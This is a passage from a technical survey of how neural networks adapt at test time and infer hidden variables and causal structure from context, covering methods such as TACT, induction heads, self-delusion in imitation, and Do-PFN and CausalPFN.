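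DeYO also did best on corruptions in the CLIP comparison, but its assumption does not guarantee high accuracy. In Hwang and colleagues' stream of single shuffled images, DeYO's accuracy averaged 42.9% and was 18.9% on fog. ReCAP, a later method that also selects images by how reliable their predictions seem, averaged 46.9%.

Liu and colleagues' method, TACT, uses more explicit causal knowledge. It makes many copies of each test input that differ only in features assumed not to cause the label, such as the colour of the stain on a tissue sample. It finds the direction in which the network's representation varies most across the copies, and removes that direction before classifying. If the representations vary only along a "stain" direction, removing it stops the prediction from depending on the stain. One version, TACT-adapt, also updates the network's weights using these predictions.

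For each dataset, the table compares TACT-adapt with the best method that makes no causal assumption. Scores are percentage accuracy, except on CivilComments, which uses worst-group accuracy, and Birdcalls, a set of bird recordings, which uses macro F1 (F1 averaged over species, also shown as a percentage). Liu and colleagues tuned every method with the test labels, so the comparison is even in that respect.

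| Dataset | No adaptation | Best non-causal method | TACT-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 55.4 | 56.6 | 72.0 |
| Birdcalls | 22.7 | 27.4 | 31.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 62.3 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

TACT's only clear win is on CivilComments. The difference on Birdcalls is comparable to the variation between runs, and the other three results are practically ties. For CivilComments, Liu and colleagues made the copies by adding short sentences that mention demographic groups, so they built into TACT exactly which feature to ignore. The other methods didn't have this information. A good control would average the unadapted model's predictions over the same edited comments, to separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of the trimming. On ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 nobody knew what had changed, so Liu and colleagues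 had to use general-purpose image edits, and TACT's advantage nearly disappeared.

The causal knowledge in TACT therefore comes from the engineer. TACT also assumes that the shift changes neither the features that cause the label nor their relation to it. The unlabelled data help locate the unwanted feature inside the network but don't establish that it is unwanted.

Some methods infer a causal graph at test time. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) generates training datasets from graphs that fit the test data, and trains a model on them to recover the true graph. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) extends the idea to data from interventions. Both methods infer the graph as the answer to the task, and neither uses it to correct another predictor for a shift.

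### A few labelled examples

If the classifier is told that the three images show a dog and two cats, the same kind of update can correct its predictions. To lower its log loss, it now moves β by the average difference between the true labels (1 for a dog, 0 for a cat) and its probabilities. The first step lowers β by 0.29, whereas the entropy step raised it by 0.06. After the second step, the probabilities of "dog" are 0.82, 0.47 and 0.27, so all three predictions are right.

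Labels help a lot on real images too. In *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), a method that requested labels for fewer than 300 test images beat all the methods that used none by a wide margin. In the experiment with varying batch sizes, some human labels cut Tent's error from 35.9% to 16.4%, partly because they helped in choosing better settings during adaptation. Labels also reveal concept shifts, or changes in P(Y|X), that unlabelled inputs can't. *AdapTable* (2024) cites evidence that in tabular data these shifts are more common and more damaging than changes in P(X).

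Test-time training on ARC puzzles belongs with these labelled methods, although the rotation task is also called test-time training. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after an unstated rule is applied, and asks for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. Some successful systems update a language model separately for each puzzle, starting from the original weights each time. They hold out each pair in turn and train the model to predict its second grid from its first grid and the other pairs. They also add rotated and recoloured versions to get more training data.

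This is refitting, because every pair includes the right answer. It can produce a rule that appeared nowhere in the model's earlier training, which Tent can't do. But the update only has to reproduce the example grids. If the examples contain only red shapes that move to the right, they can't show whether blue shapes would move too. Whether the model learns to move all shapes or only red ones then depends on its earlier training and on the extra versions of the examples its designers chose to add.

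## Whether models find the hidden variable and whether they use it

A network that predicts well after a shift may have inferred what changed, or it may be using a method that doesn't require that information. Both are possible even in a simple regression. Suppose the targets follow y = 2x, and the context contains the pairs (−1, −2), (0.5, 1) and (1, 2). A network could estimate the hidden task variable, which is the weight 2, and multiply each new input by it. It could also average the targets in the context, giving more weight to examples whose inputs are close to the new one. For x = 0.9 the two methods give similar answers. For x = 3 the first gives 6, but the second can't give more than 2, because an average can't exceed the largest target in the context.

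Attention can easily compute weighted averages of this kind, so transformers might tend to use the second method. This might be why they often fail on unfamiliar data. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* by building a transformer that can't compare the query with the examples directly.

### A transformer with a bottleneck

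Their standard model is an eight-layer transformer that reads the context and the query together. In the alternative, a four-layer transformer reads only the context and compresses it into one fixed-size vector, the bottleneck. A second network, either a transformer or a plain feed-forward network, then predicts the target from this vector and the query, so the vector has to contain everything about the examples that is needed for the prediction. In linear regression, the shortest adequate summary is the weight itself.

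Mittal and colleagues gave both models a comparable number of parameters and trained them from scratch on each task, with 16 to 128 examples per context. The regression and classification tasks are synthetic. In Raven's matrices, a puzzle from IQ tests, the context is two complete rows of a grid, and the model must fill in the last cell of the third row by the same rule.

Alchemy is a game in which potions turn stones into other stones. Its hidden variable has three parts: a causal graph of the possible transformations, and two maps that link the appearance of stones and potions to their underlying kinds. The 109 graphs, 48 potion maps and 32 stone maps combine into 167,424 environments, of which Mittal and colleagues kept 100,000 for testing.

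The gene task uses real experiments in which biologists targeted one or two genes and measured the activity of 5,000 genes in many cells. The context contains cells from one experiment, and the query is another cell from the same experiment with half of its measurements masked. The hidden variable is the set of targeted genes, so the intervention is latent.

| Task | Hidden variable | What was new in the shifted test | Result of the shift |
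|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Weights or amplitudes | Queries three times as spread out | Both models got much worse, the standard one slightly less so |
| Classification | Weights | Queries three times as spread out | Both did fairly well |
| Raven's matrices | Rule | New combinations of familiar parts | Both did fairly well |
| Alchemy | Graph and two maps | New combinations of familiar parts | Both did fairly well |
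| Gene knockouts | Targeted genes | New pairs of genes | Both did fairly well |

Without a shift, the two models were about equally accurate, though the standard one was usually slightly more accurate. The bottleneck therefore had no clear benefit in either test.

A model can succeed on new pairs of genes without identifying the genes. The other cells in the context come from the same experiment and have no masked measurements, so averaging their measurements gives a reasonable prediction for the masked ones. This is refitting, and it works for any pair of genes. Alchemy may also allow a shortcut, since each potion changes only one of a stone's three properties and a long context may contain the answer to the query.

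### Why finding the variable didn't help

The bottleneck might have failed to extract the hidden variable, or the second network might have failed to use it. To find out, Mittal and colleagues trained linear probes on the bottleneck vector without letting the probes influence the model. The probes recovered the true variable accurately in most tasks, but not in classification or the harder regression tasks. Training the bottleneck to encode the true variable made almost no difference to accuracy, apart from a small gain on Raven's matrices.

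They then replaced the second network with the true formula, on tasks where they knew it. In linear regression, for example, the model converted the bottleneck vector into a weight and multiplied it by the query. Accuracy under the shift improved greatly, and the model essentially solved most of the tasks. The exception was a regression with targets generated by a small neural network, where the hidden variable consists of about 200 weights, which are probably too hard to infer from the context.

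A network can have the weight and the query and still get their product wrong. The feed-forward version does so because it computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, and within each piece, raising the query x by 1 changes the output by a fixed amount. The correct amount is the hidden weight, which can take any value. Many small pieces can approximate the product closely within the training range, but further out only a few large pieces remain, so the approximation is worse there.

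The design of the regression test also makes this result less surprising. The contexts came from the training distribution and only the queries were more spread out. Estimating the weight was therefore no harder than in training, and only the second network received unfamiliar inputs. In Raven's matrices, Alchemy and the gene task, the hidden variable itself was new, but the standard model had no large failure there that a bottleneck could fix. The experiment shows that finding the right variable isn't enough for generalisation. It is weaker evidence about whether finding it would help when the context comes from an unfamiliar domain.

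Mittal and colleagues suggest that learning the hidden variable may still be necessary, but their results don't establish this. They also conjecture that methods that avoid inferring the variable are more robust in the hardest regression task. In linear regression with about 100 inputs, larger models and longer contexts made the weights easier to read from the bottleneck, but the standard transformer still reliably did better unless the bottleneck model had the true formula.

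### What a probe can't establish

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information in a form that the probe can extract. The network may not use that information, and may not even have computed it, as with the ForkWorld probes that could have inferred the domain from the goal. A powerful enough probe could extract from the raw context any variable that the network can infer from it. Mittal and colleagues therefore ran the same linear probes on the raw examples. These did much worse than the probes on the bottleneck, so the network must have done some of the computation needed to extract the variable.

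Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by changing the activations that seem to encode it and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly. Mittal and colleagues did this in Alchemy using distributed alignment search. They ran the model on two environments that differed in only one part of the hidden variable, such as the causal graph. They then copied a ten-dimensional subspace of the activations from the second run into the first. If this subspace encodes the graph and the model uses it, the model should now predict the stone that the potion would produce under the second graph. They used some pairs of environments to learn which ten dimensions to copy and tested those dimensions on other pairs.

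Swapping the graph often leaves the right answer unchanged, so the score is corrected for this. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time without copying and 90% with it, the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Copying worked for the bottleneck model but not for the standard transformer.

So the second network does use the hidden variable in Alchemy, which qualifies the general claim that it "struggles" to do so. A network can use a hidden variable correctly on familiar queries but misapply it on extreme ones. The negative result for the standard transformer is harder to interpret, because the transformer may spread the same information over many layers and positions, where the search could miss it.

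Changing activations reveals causes inside the network, but it works just as well when the variable is a regression weight, which may have nothing to do with causes in the data. In Alchemy, the variable includes a causal graph, so the successful swaps are fairly good evidence that this model infers causal relations from its context and uses them.

### Choosing which earlier token matters

Other researchers look for the parts of a transformer that do the inferring. The best-known example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) study in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction circuit predicts B the next time A appears. One attention head copies information about each token into the position after it. A second head, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of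 the current token, and copies it as the prediction. Induction heads emerge during training at the same time as a sharp drop in loss. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, note that people widely cite this timing as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general.

An ordinary induction head always uses the same rule to decide where to copy from. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a task in which the position to copy from changes between sequences. Each token depends on the token k places earlier, where the lag k is fixed within a sequence. The transition probabilities are the same in all sequences, so the lag is the only hidden variable.

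For example, suppose there are only two letters, A and B, and each letter repeats the one k places earlier with probability 0.9, where k is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The first two letters are random. If the sequence starts A B A, the third letter has a probability of 0.1 under lag 1 and 0.9 under lag 2, so the posterior probability of lag 2 is 0.9. The next letter is B with probability 0.9 under lag 2 and 0.1 under lag 1, so the Bayes-optimal predictor gives B a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

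A general-purpose model could learn how often each token follows every possible string of earlier tokens. With five tokens and lags up to 3, that means estimating frequencies for 5⁴ = 625 strings from one sequence. Identifying the lag takes far less data. D'Angelo and colleagues construct a transformer that does this in three layers, here with possible lags of 1, 2 and 3:

1. At each position, the first layer looks one, two and three tokens back. It gives each lag a score, which is the probability of the current token under that lag divided by the sum of the probabilities under all three.
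2. The second layer collects these scores from the whole sequence. The first layer stores them by position, so averaging neighbouring tokens would mix the scores of different lags. Three attention heads avoid this by each reading every third token, starting from different places.
3. The third layer adds up the scores for each lag and attends to the token at the lag with the highest total. The output layer converts this token into probabilities for the next one.

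The third layer gives lag k a weight proportional to exp(β × average score of lag k), so a large β puts nearly all the weight on one lag. This differs from Bayesian updating, which would multiply the probabilities under each lag, so it takes a separate argument to show that the correct lag has the highest average score.

With two lags, let p(s) and q(s) be the probabilities that the correct and the wrong lag give to the next token s. The token really follows p, so the correct lag's expected lead is

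Σ p(p − q)/(p + q) = ½ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q).

The two sides are equal because Σ (p² − q²)/(p + q) = Σ (p − q) = 0. The right side is positive unless both lags make the same prediction. In the example with two letters, the correct lag leads by 0.64 on average whenever the lags disagree. Its total therefore ends up higher over a long sequence, and the transformer chooses the same lag as maximum likelihood.

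D'Angelo and colleagues prove the inequality for two lags and a few other special cases. For the general case they have only numerical evidence, so the abstract's statement that they prove convergence is a little too strong.

Transformers trained on sequences of 128 tokens matched the constructed transformer. Their attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to the construction's, while the second layer collected the scores somewhat differently. Two-layer transformers failed with every number of heads tried. When the second layer had only one head, training produced a better solution than the corresponding construction, but D'Angelo and colleagues couldn't work out how it functions.

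All the lags in these tests had occurred in training, so the model only had to recognise which familiar lag was in force.

### A separate parent for every token

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a much richer hidden structure. Each token after the first depends on one randomly chosen earlier token, its parent, and different positions can have parents at different distances. The context contains several sequences with the same parents, and the model has to predict the tokens of another such sequence.

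For position h, the posterior probability that position j is its parent is proportional to

Π π(token at h | token at j),

where π is the transition probability and the product runs over the example sequences. Wei and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to compute this. In the first layer, one head per example retrieves the token at the same position in that example. The second layer adds up the log probabilities for each possible parent, and its attention weights become the posterior. The proof treats attention in the first layer as perfectly sharp. Two layers probably suffice here, unlike in the lag task, because the examples line up position by position, while the evidence about a lag is scattered along a single sequence.

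Wei and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the ones in the proof. Adding the same number to the score of every possible parent doesn't change the posterior, and after they allowed for this, the remaining error was below 0.05. This is stronger evidence than similar predictions would be, because it concerns the calculation itself.

With ten tokens there are 362,880 possible sets of parents. The model infers each parent separately, so it can handle combinations it never saw in training. This goes beyond recognising a familiar domain, although the model still relies on the transition probabilities staying the same. When the tokens were continuous vectors, the constructed form of attention could no longer reproduce the Bayesian calculation exactly, because it can't include a term for the squared length of a possible parent. The trained model was noticeably worse than the Bayesian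 one with few examples but came close with about 20.

### Dependency patterns and causes

In both works, the "causal structure" that the transformer infers is a dependency pattern, meaning which earlier tokens help to predict later ones. A parent always comes before its child, so the order of the tokens determines the direction of every arrow, and the model doesn't have to infer it.

Even when the order is fixed, a dependency pattern may not determine what an intervention would do. Suppose one computer draws a whole sequence in advance and then displays it one token at a time. If somebody changes a displayed token, the later tokens stay the same. A second computer draws each token based on the displayed value of its parent, so changing a token affects the tokens that depend on it. Both computers can produce the same training data and therefore the same trained transformer, which would make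 the same predictions after the change in either case.

In the experiments, the programs that generate the data draw each token based on its parent, so the dependency pattern is also a causal graph. But the transformers would have learned the same thing even if the pattern weren't causal.

### What would have happened

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained models on questions that are causal in a stronger sense. Each context contains pairs (x, y) that follow y = βx + u, where the weight β is the same for the whole context and the noise u differs from pair to pair. The model then receives a pointer to one of the pairs and a new value of x, and must predict what y would have been in that pair with the new x.

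Suppose β = 2 and the pair is (3, 7), so the noise must have been 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. An ordinary regression with noise averaging zero would predict 10, because it treats the question as one about a new pair. In general, the answer for a pair (x, y) and a new input x′ is

y′ = y + β(x′ − x).

The model therefore needs one hidden variable shared by all the examples and another specific to one example. But the formula doesn't contain u. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the noise can be recovered from x and y, the answer is a function of the observed values and the new input. A network can thus answer correctly without computing the noise as a separate step, and we can't tell from a low error whether it does.

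Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network all learned the task, and the transformer needed the fewest examples. Transformers without attention didn't learn it, as expected, since nothing else in a transformer moves information between tokens. A transformer with eight attention heads in a single layer did no better with 50 examples than with one, but it improved when those heads were spread over several layers. Training also had to include enough different tasks, effectively about ten.

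If the noise multiplies the effect, as in y = βxu, the answer is yx′/x, so the model doesn't need β either. But the transformer's error was larger here, at about 5.5% of the variance of the answers, compared with under 2% for two other nonlinear versions. This is probably because dividing by x magnifies small mistakes when x is close to zero. The models also made some progress on a predator-prey simulation, where they had to continue an alternative history with the same random disturbances.

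Miller and colleagues always had X cause Y and trained the models on the correct counterfactual answers. If Y had caused X, setting x to 5 would have left y at 7. As in the regressions with a change point, the pairs in the context could look the same in both cases, so the models learned which variable was the cause from the training answers and not from the context. In a new domain where Y caused X, they would have no way to detect the difference.

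### Maps that appear without being used

Large language models seem to infer hidden structure from their context as well. In *ICLR* (2025), whose title stands for "In-Context Learning of Representations", Park and colleagues gave models random walks on a grid of unrelated words. Each word in the sequence was a neighbour of the one before it. After enough steps, the models predicted valid next words, and their average activations for the words were arranged like the grid. Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

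E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where h is a word's average activation and the sum runs over neighbouring words. The energy falls as neighbours become more similar. It would also be zero if all the words had the same activation, so a low value alone doesn't prove that a map exists.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation than the natural interpretation that the model first builds a map of the grid and then uses it to predict the next word. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two words must be neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid prediction after "apple". An induction circuit can make this prediction without a map.

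The map itself could be a by-product of the heads that copy information from the previous token. Take three words A, B and C in a row, and give them perpendicular activation vectors of length 1. All the squared distances between them are 2. Now add to each word the average of the words that can come before it:

A′ = A + B, B′ = B + (A + C)/2, C′ = C + B.

The squared distance between neighbours falls to 0.5, while the distance between A′ and C′ is still 2. The words are now in the right order, although nothing has inferred a map.

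Removing the heads that make up induction circuits substantially reduced the model's accuracy. When only the induction heads were removed, the model's map of the grid was still visible in its activations, so the map alone isn't enough for good predictions. The model may still use the map to some extent. Induction circuits also don't explain all in-context learning. Minegishi's *Beyond Induction Heads* found that when a model has to infer a task from examples, it goes through several phases in training, each with a different circuit.

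Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested directly whether models can use the map. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if one can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. Four open-weight models reliably continued a random walk when the continuation came directly after it. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, even though the map was just as clear. This drop fits the induction explanation, because the last token before the answer is no longer a word from the grid, so an induction circuit has no grid word to look up.

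In a second task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. Such pairs never appeared side by side in the walk, so the models couldn't copy the answers from it. They got about 40% right on a grid of 16 words and mostly did worse on larger ones. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The activations also reflected the grid less clearly during the examples than during the walk. Leading reasoning models from early 2026, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better but were still unreliable.

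## When observing and intervening give different answers

Copying from earlier in the context, as an induction circuit does, works well when a model only observes. It can fail once the model acts, because an outcome that followed someone else's action may not follow when the model takes the same action.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but never sees the prize's location beforehand. Every record ends with a prize, so the model learns that opening a box yields a prize with probability 1, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

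Now the model imitates the expert. Half of the records begin with box 1 and half with box 2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. It then adds this choice to its context and updates by Bayes' rule. In training, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so

P(prize in 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is certain that it will find the prize, although the chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

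Treating the choice as an intervention fixes the error. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each location by the probability of the choice given that location. The model chose without knowing the location, so it should drop the second factor, which leaves the prior of one half. The model can still learn from what it finds. For example, if it finds a frog in box 1, it can infer that the prize is in box 2.

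In the expert's records, the prize's location is a confounder, a common cause of the choice and the outcome. Dropping the factor is right only because somebody hid the prize before the choice. If a stagehand instead slipped the prize into whichever box the player opened, the expert's records would look exactly the same, but the model's certainty would be justified. So the records alone can't determine which update is correct, however many there are.

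### A belief that survives losing

Opening the box ends the delusion in this game, but it can last much longer when outcomes are noisy. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the expert picks the better one 90% of the time. An imitator picks machine A at random. Conditioning on this choice, as if the expert had made it, raises the odds that A is the better machine from 1:1 to 9:1. If A doesn't pay, the odds fall only to 6:1. Picking A again raises them to 54:1, and a second loss lowers them to 36:1. The odds in favor of A therefore rise with every play, even if A never pays. If the imitator treated its choices as interventions, the odds would be 2:3 after one loss and 4:9 after two, and it would soon try the other machine.

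*Shaking the foundations* includes a simulation of five such machines, or arms, over twenty rounds. When the imitator conditioned on its own actions, only one of three runs settled on the best arm. In another, it chose the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. When it treated its actions as interventions, all three runs ended on the best arm. Three runs are weak evidence, but the odds above explain why the two methods should differ.

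A network can learn the correct update without storing a causal graph. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the network predicts the expert's action and then acts on its own choice. The expert reveals what it would have done, and a log loss penalizes the network if it predicted this badly. But only the network's own choice and the result go into the context. This procedure produces sequences in which the choice carries no information about the location of the prize, so the ordinary Bayesian prediction is also the correct interventional one.

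This requires an expert who can respond to the network's own attempts, so recorded demonstrations aren't enough. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the network picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what the network would have found. Using the ending of a recording in which the expert opened box 2 would always supply a prize, because the expert always found one there.

The same problem arises for language models, because their own words become part of their context. A model can mistakenly treat words it made up as evidence about what the user knows and wants, as if the user had written them. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the context is informative. Chat models now also train on their own outputs through reinforcement learning, which should weaken the delusion further but may not remove it.

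### Records that point the wrong way

A confounder can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose doctors give an ointment mostly to patients with severe infections:

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The ointment raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both groups, yet treated patients recover less often overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the pooled data. If the hospital treated everyone, 70% would recover, compared with 60% if it treated no one. But a model given records that omit severity has only the last row, where the ointment seems to lower recovery by 14 points. Its predictions of recovery stay accurate as long as the doctors keep choosing whom to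 treat in the same way. If the hospital stops using the ointment because of those predictions, recovery will fall.

*Evidence-Type Competition*, by Xining Xun, tests small language models on simulated worlds of this kind, each with 5 to 12 variables. A hidden common cause pushes X up and Y down, while X pushes Y up. In all 50 test worlds, the correlation between X and Y is negative and the true effect is positive. The context contains a few records from the world, and the model must predict what Y would be if somebody set X to a given value. Xun repeats the query for several values of X to get a predicted slope, then compares it with the true slope.

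The records can be observational, meaning passively collected, or probes, which show how the variables responded when somebody set X. Xun trained a separate network of about 26 million parameters for each kind of context, all using the correct answers to interventional queries.

| Records in context | Correct direction | Flat | Reversed | Average predicted slope / true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
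| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Observational and probes | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Probes only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

The first row isn't very surprising. Four passive records can't reveal a hidden common cause, and Xun points out that few pairs of variables in a world are confounded, so following the correlation gives the right direction for most training queries. Training therefore roughly rewards copying the correlation. Adding more interventional queries to the training mixture made the predicted slopes steeper, but they still had the wrong sign.

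The contexts in the middle row did contain evidence of the true direction. They had only two probes, but giving the network four at test time didn't change any of the three counts.

### What deleting the records shows

When Xun deleted the observational records from the mixed contexts, the same network got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, and its average slope rose to 0.56 times the true slope. In a larger test of 37 worlds with four probes each, the network got the direction right in 31 worlds when the context also had one observational record, 22 when it had two and 17 when it had four.

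The content of the records mattered as well as their presence. In 33 worlds, the network was right 16 times with the world's own records and 25 times when zeros replaced all their values. It was right 20 times with scrambled values and 21 times with records from another world. Xun also copied activations from a run with zeros into a run with the real records. Copying them at the positions of the observational records, in any of the first few layers, restored almost the whole slope. No small set of attention heads accounted for the effect.

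Random variation in the probes limits how precisely this kind of test can measure direction. Even a perfect least-squares fit to four probes would get the sign wrong 26% of the time. Averaging predictions over eight sets of records, as we did for all the counts in the table, lowers this to 9%. Noise alone would therefore produce the 4 reversals with probes only, but the counts of 19 and 29 are far too high for noise to explain.

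A more serious problem is that every world in training and in the main test had a positive effect. A network that ignored its context and always answered "up" would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun found this bias by converting worlds from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions, into the same format. In 27 confounded worlds with a negative effect, the probe-only network got the direction wrong 24 times and the mixed network 25 times. So the 41 correct answers don't show that the network read the direction from its probes. Deleting the observational records may also have returned the network to its default answer, rather than letting it use an ability the records had suppressed.

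Xun then retrained both networks on worlds with effects of either sign, which is a much better test. On worlds like those in training, the probe-only network's slope averaged 0.74 of the true one, so a network can learn direction from probes. The mixed network's slope averaged −0.06, which gives no sign that it learned to use its probes. That doesn't fit Xun's summary that the ability is in the weights and the context switches it off. The observational records may have interfered with learning to use the probes as well as with using them. On the CLadder worlds, the bias towards positive answers remained after retraining.

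At a larger scale, the results are mixed. With 0.93 billion parameters, the mixed network reversed the direction in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, compared with 3 of 50 for the probe-only network. But the share of correct directions was nearly the same (27% and 28%), because the larger probe-only network mostly predicted flat lines. Both larger networks had the same number of training steps as the small ones, so they may have needed more.

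The small-scale pattern is stable across training runs. Three mixed networks each got 18 worlds right, and a second probe-only network got 44. But the study has one author and covers one family of simulated worlds, with only a handful of records per context. It shows that a network can fail to use interventional evidence in its context, but it's weak evidence about how often large language models do so.

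### Backgrounds and birds

A cue can also mislead a model that only observes, if a shift breaks the correlation that made the cue useful. *In-Context Adaptation* (2026) adapts a benchmark from research on invariance and gives transformers a few demonstrations from a new environment. Transformers trained by next-token prediction tended to follow spurious correlations and reasoned poorly. Reconstructing the context, a method the paper calls Adaptive Context Engineering, improved their results significantly.

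*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan et al., 2024) examines this kind of failure in more detail on Waterbirds. The transformer receives up to 512 labelled images as context, and the background matches the bird type in 90% of them. It then has to classify a bird from a test set where the background is uninformative.

A network trained in the ordinary way on this one task ignored its context. With 512 examples, it did no better on the hardest group of images than with two, because it had memorised what separates the two kinds of bird. Shuffling the order of the image features differently for each training sequence made memorising useless, so the network learned to use the examples, but it still relied somewhat on the background. Harutyunyan and colleagues then changed the training queries so that the background predicted the label in the context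 but not in the query. This helped most on a harder version of the dataset, where they had added a strong background signal to every image.

But the network seems to have learned to ignore one particular background without learning to recognise a misleading cue. On the harder version, the network trained on ordinary Waterbirds classified every bird on its usual background correctly and every other bird wrongly. When it had to name the background, with the bird as the misleading cue, its accuracy was 54%.

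Training on many pairs of species, each with different misleading features, produced a more general method. It worked on new species and on ordinary Waterbirds, but failed completely on the harder version, where conventional methods still learned something from 32 or more examples. So the context does contain the necessary information. About 50 of the 512 examples show a bird on the wrong background, and a method that refits carefully can exploit them. The original Harutyunyan training scheme also required knowing which feature was spurious, to build queries that broke that correlation. As in counterfactual teaching, the designers supplied the causal distinction through their choice of training data.

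### Training on simulated interventions

Other researchers supply it on a much larger scale, by training a network on many simulated worlds where they can calculate the effect of every intervention. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built *Do-PFN*, a relative of TabPFN, this way. In each training step they draw a random causal model, generate a table of passive observations, and then intervene on one binary variable, the treatment. The network receives the table, but not the causal graph, and must predict the outcome of the intervention.

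Robertson and colleagues compared Do-PFN with Dont-PFN, a network trained on the same causal models to predict ordinary observations. Across six causal graphs with 100 datasets each, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better. It also performed about as well as methods that received the true graph. They suggest that Do-PFN may first discover the causal structure and then make the appropriate adjustment, but they leave examining the network's internals to future work. A network could also predict the answer directly from the table without discovering the structure, just as Miller and colleagues' networks could answer counterfactual questions without computing the noise.

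Robertson and colleagues prove that their training moves the network towards the best approximation of the interventional distribution, on average over the causal models in training. They stress that this doesn't make every effect estimable. Suppose half of the causal models that produce the pooled ointment records have a hidden severity variable and a true effect of +10 points, while in the other half the ointment is harmful, with a true effect of −14. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then −2, which is wrong in both cases. More patient records wouldn't improve it. Only an experiment would, which is why some agents gather interventional evidence themselves.

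One of the six test graphs has a hidden confounder of this sort. Do-PFN still did better on it than the other methods, and its uncertainty estimates were high and well calibrated. Robertson and colleagues attribute the advantage to traces that causal mechanisms can leave in the data, such as the shape of the noise, which narrow down the possible effects without determining them. These traces are reliable only to the extent that real mechanisms resemble the simulated ones.

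### Excluding hidden confounders by assumption

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) excludes such ambiguous worlds from training by assuming strong ignorability. Under this assumption, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how each person would fare with or without it, and everyone has some chance of getting each treatment. The simulated worlds satisfy the assumption because a random function of the recorded characteristics sets each person's probability of treatment.

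Their main theorem shows why the exclusion matters. As the number of observations grows, the ideal predictor's estimates converge to the true expected outcomes for almost every world in the prior if and only if those outcomes are identifiable across the prior. Identifiable here means that worlds producing the same observations also have the same expected outcomes under treatment, apart from negligible exceptions. The proof groups worlds that produce the same observations. Enough data will identify the right group but can never distinguish the worlds within it, so the expected outcomes must be the same throughout the group for the estimates to converge to the true values. Garg and colleagues' theorem about unlabelled data has much the same logic.

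The theorem doesn't guarantee that the prior includes the real world. Given the pooled ointment records and no measure of severity, a perfect version of CausalPFN would converge on the wrong estimate, that the ointment lowers recovery by 14 points, and its stated uncertainty would shrink as more data came in. Even without hidden confounders, Balazadeh and colleagues observed severe overconfidence when they tested a network on a different family of functions from the one in its training. Recalibrating the network on the observed outcomes fixed this in their tests, but it can't fix the ointment example, because the wrong causal model predicts the observed outcomes well.

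When the assumption holds, CausalPFN is quite accurate. Across 310 standard test datasets, it had the best average rank for estimating effects on individuals (2.3, against 3.6 for the runner-up). Two older methods ranked slightly ahead of it for estimating average effects. Several older methods also had lower errors on individual effects in the ACIC 2016 benchmark, which supplied only 10 of the 310 datasets.

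Ordinary TabPFN, which has no causal training, was surprisingly competitive when Balazadeh and colleagues used it to predict each person's outcome with and without treatment. On ACIC 2016 it beat CausalPFN, with an error of 0.54 against 0.92. This makes sense because, under strong ignorability, the average outcome of treating people with given characteristics equals the average outcome among such people who were treated. Once someone has established that the table contains every relevant common cause, a model can answer an interventional question by predicting outcomes from the observed data.

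The same division of labour is explicit in the case of a third model, CausalFM. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that the practitioner should use domain knowledge to establish whether the effect is identifiable, and that the network can then learn to estimate it as a purely statistical task.

### The same world through different variables

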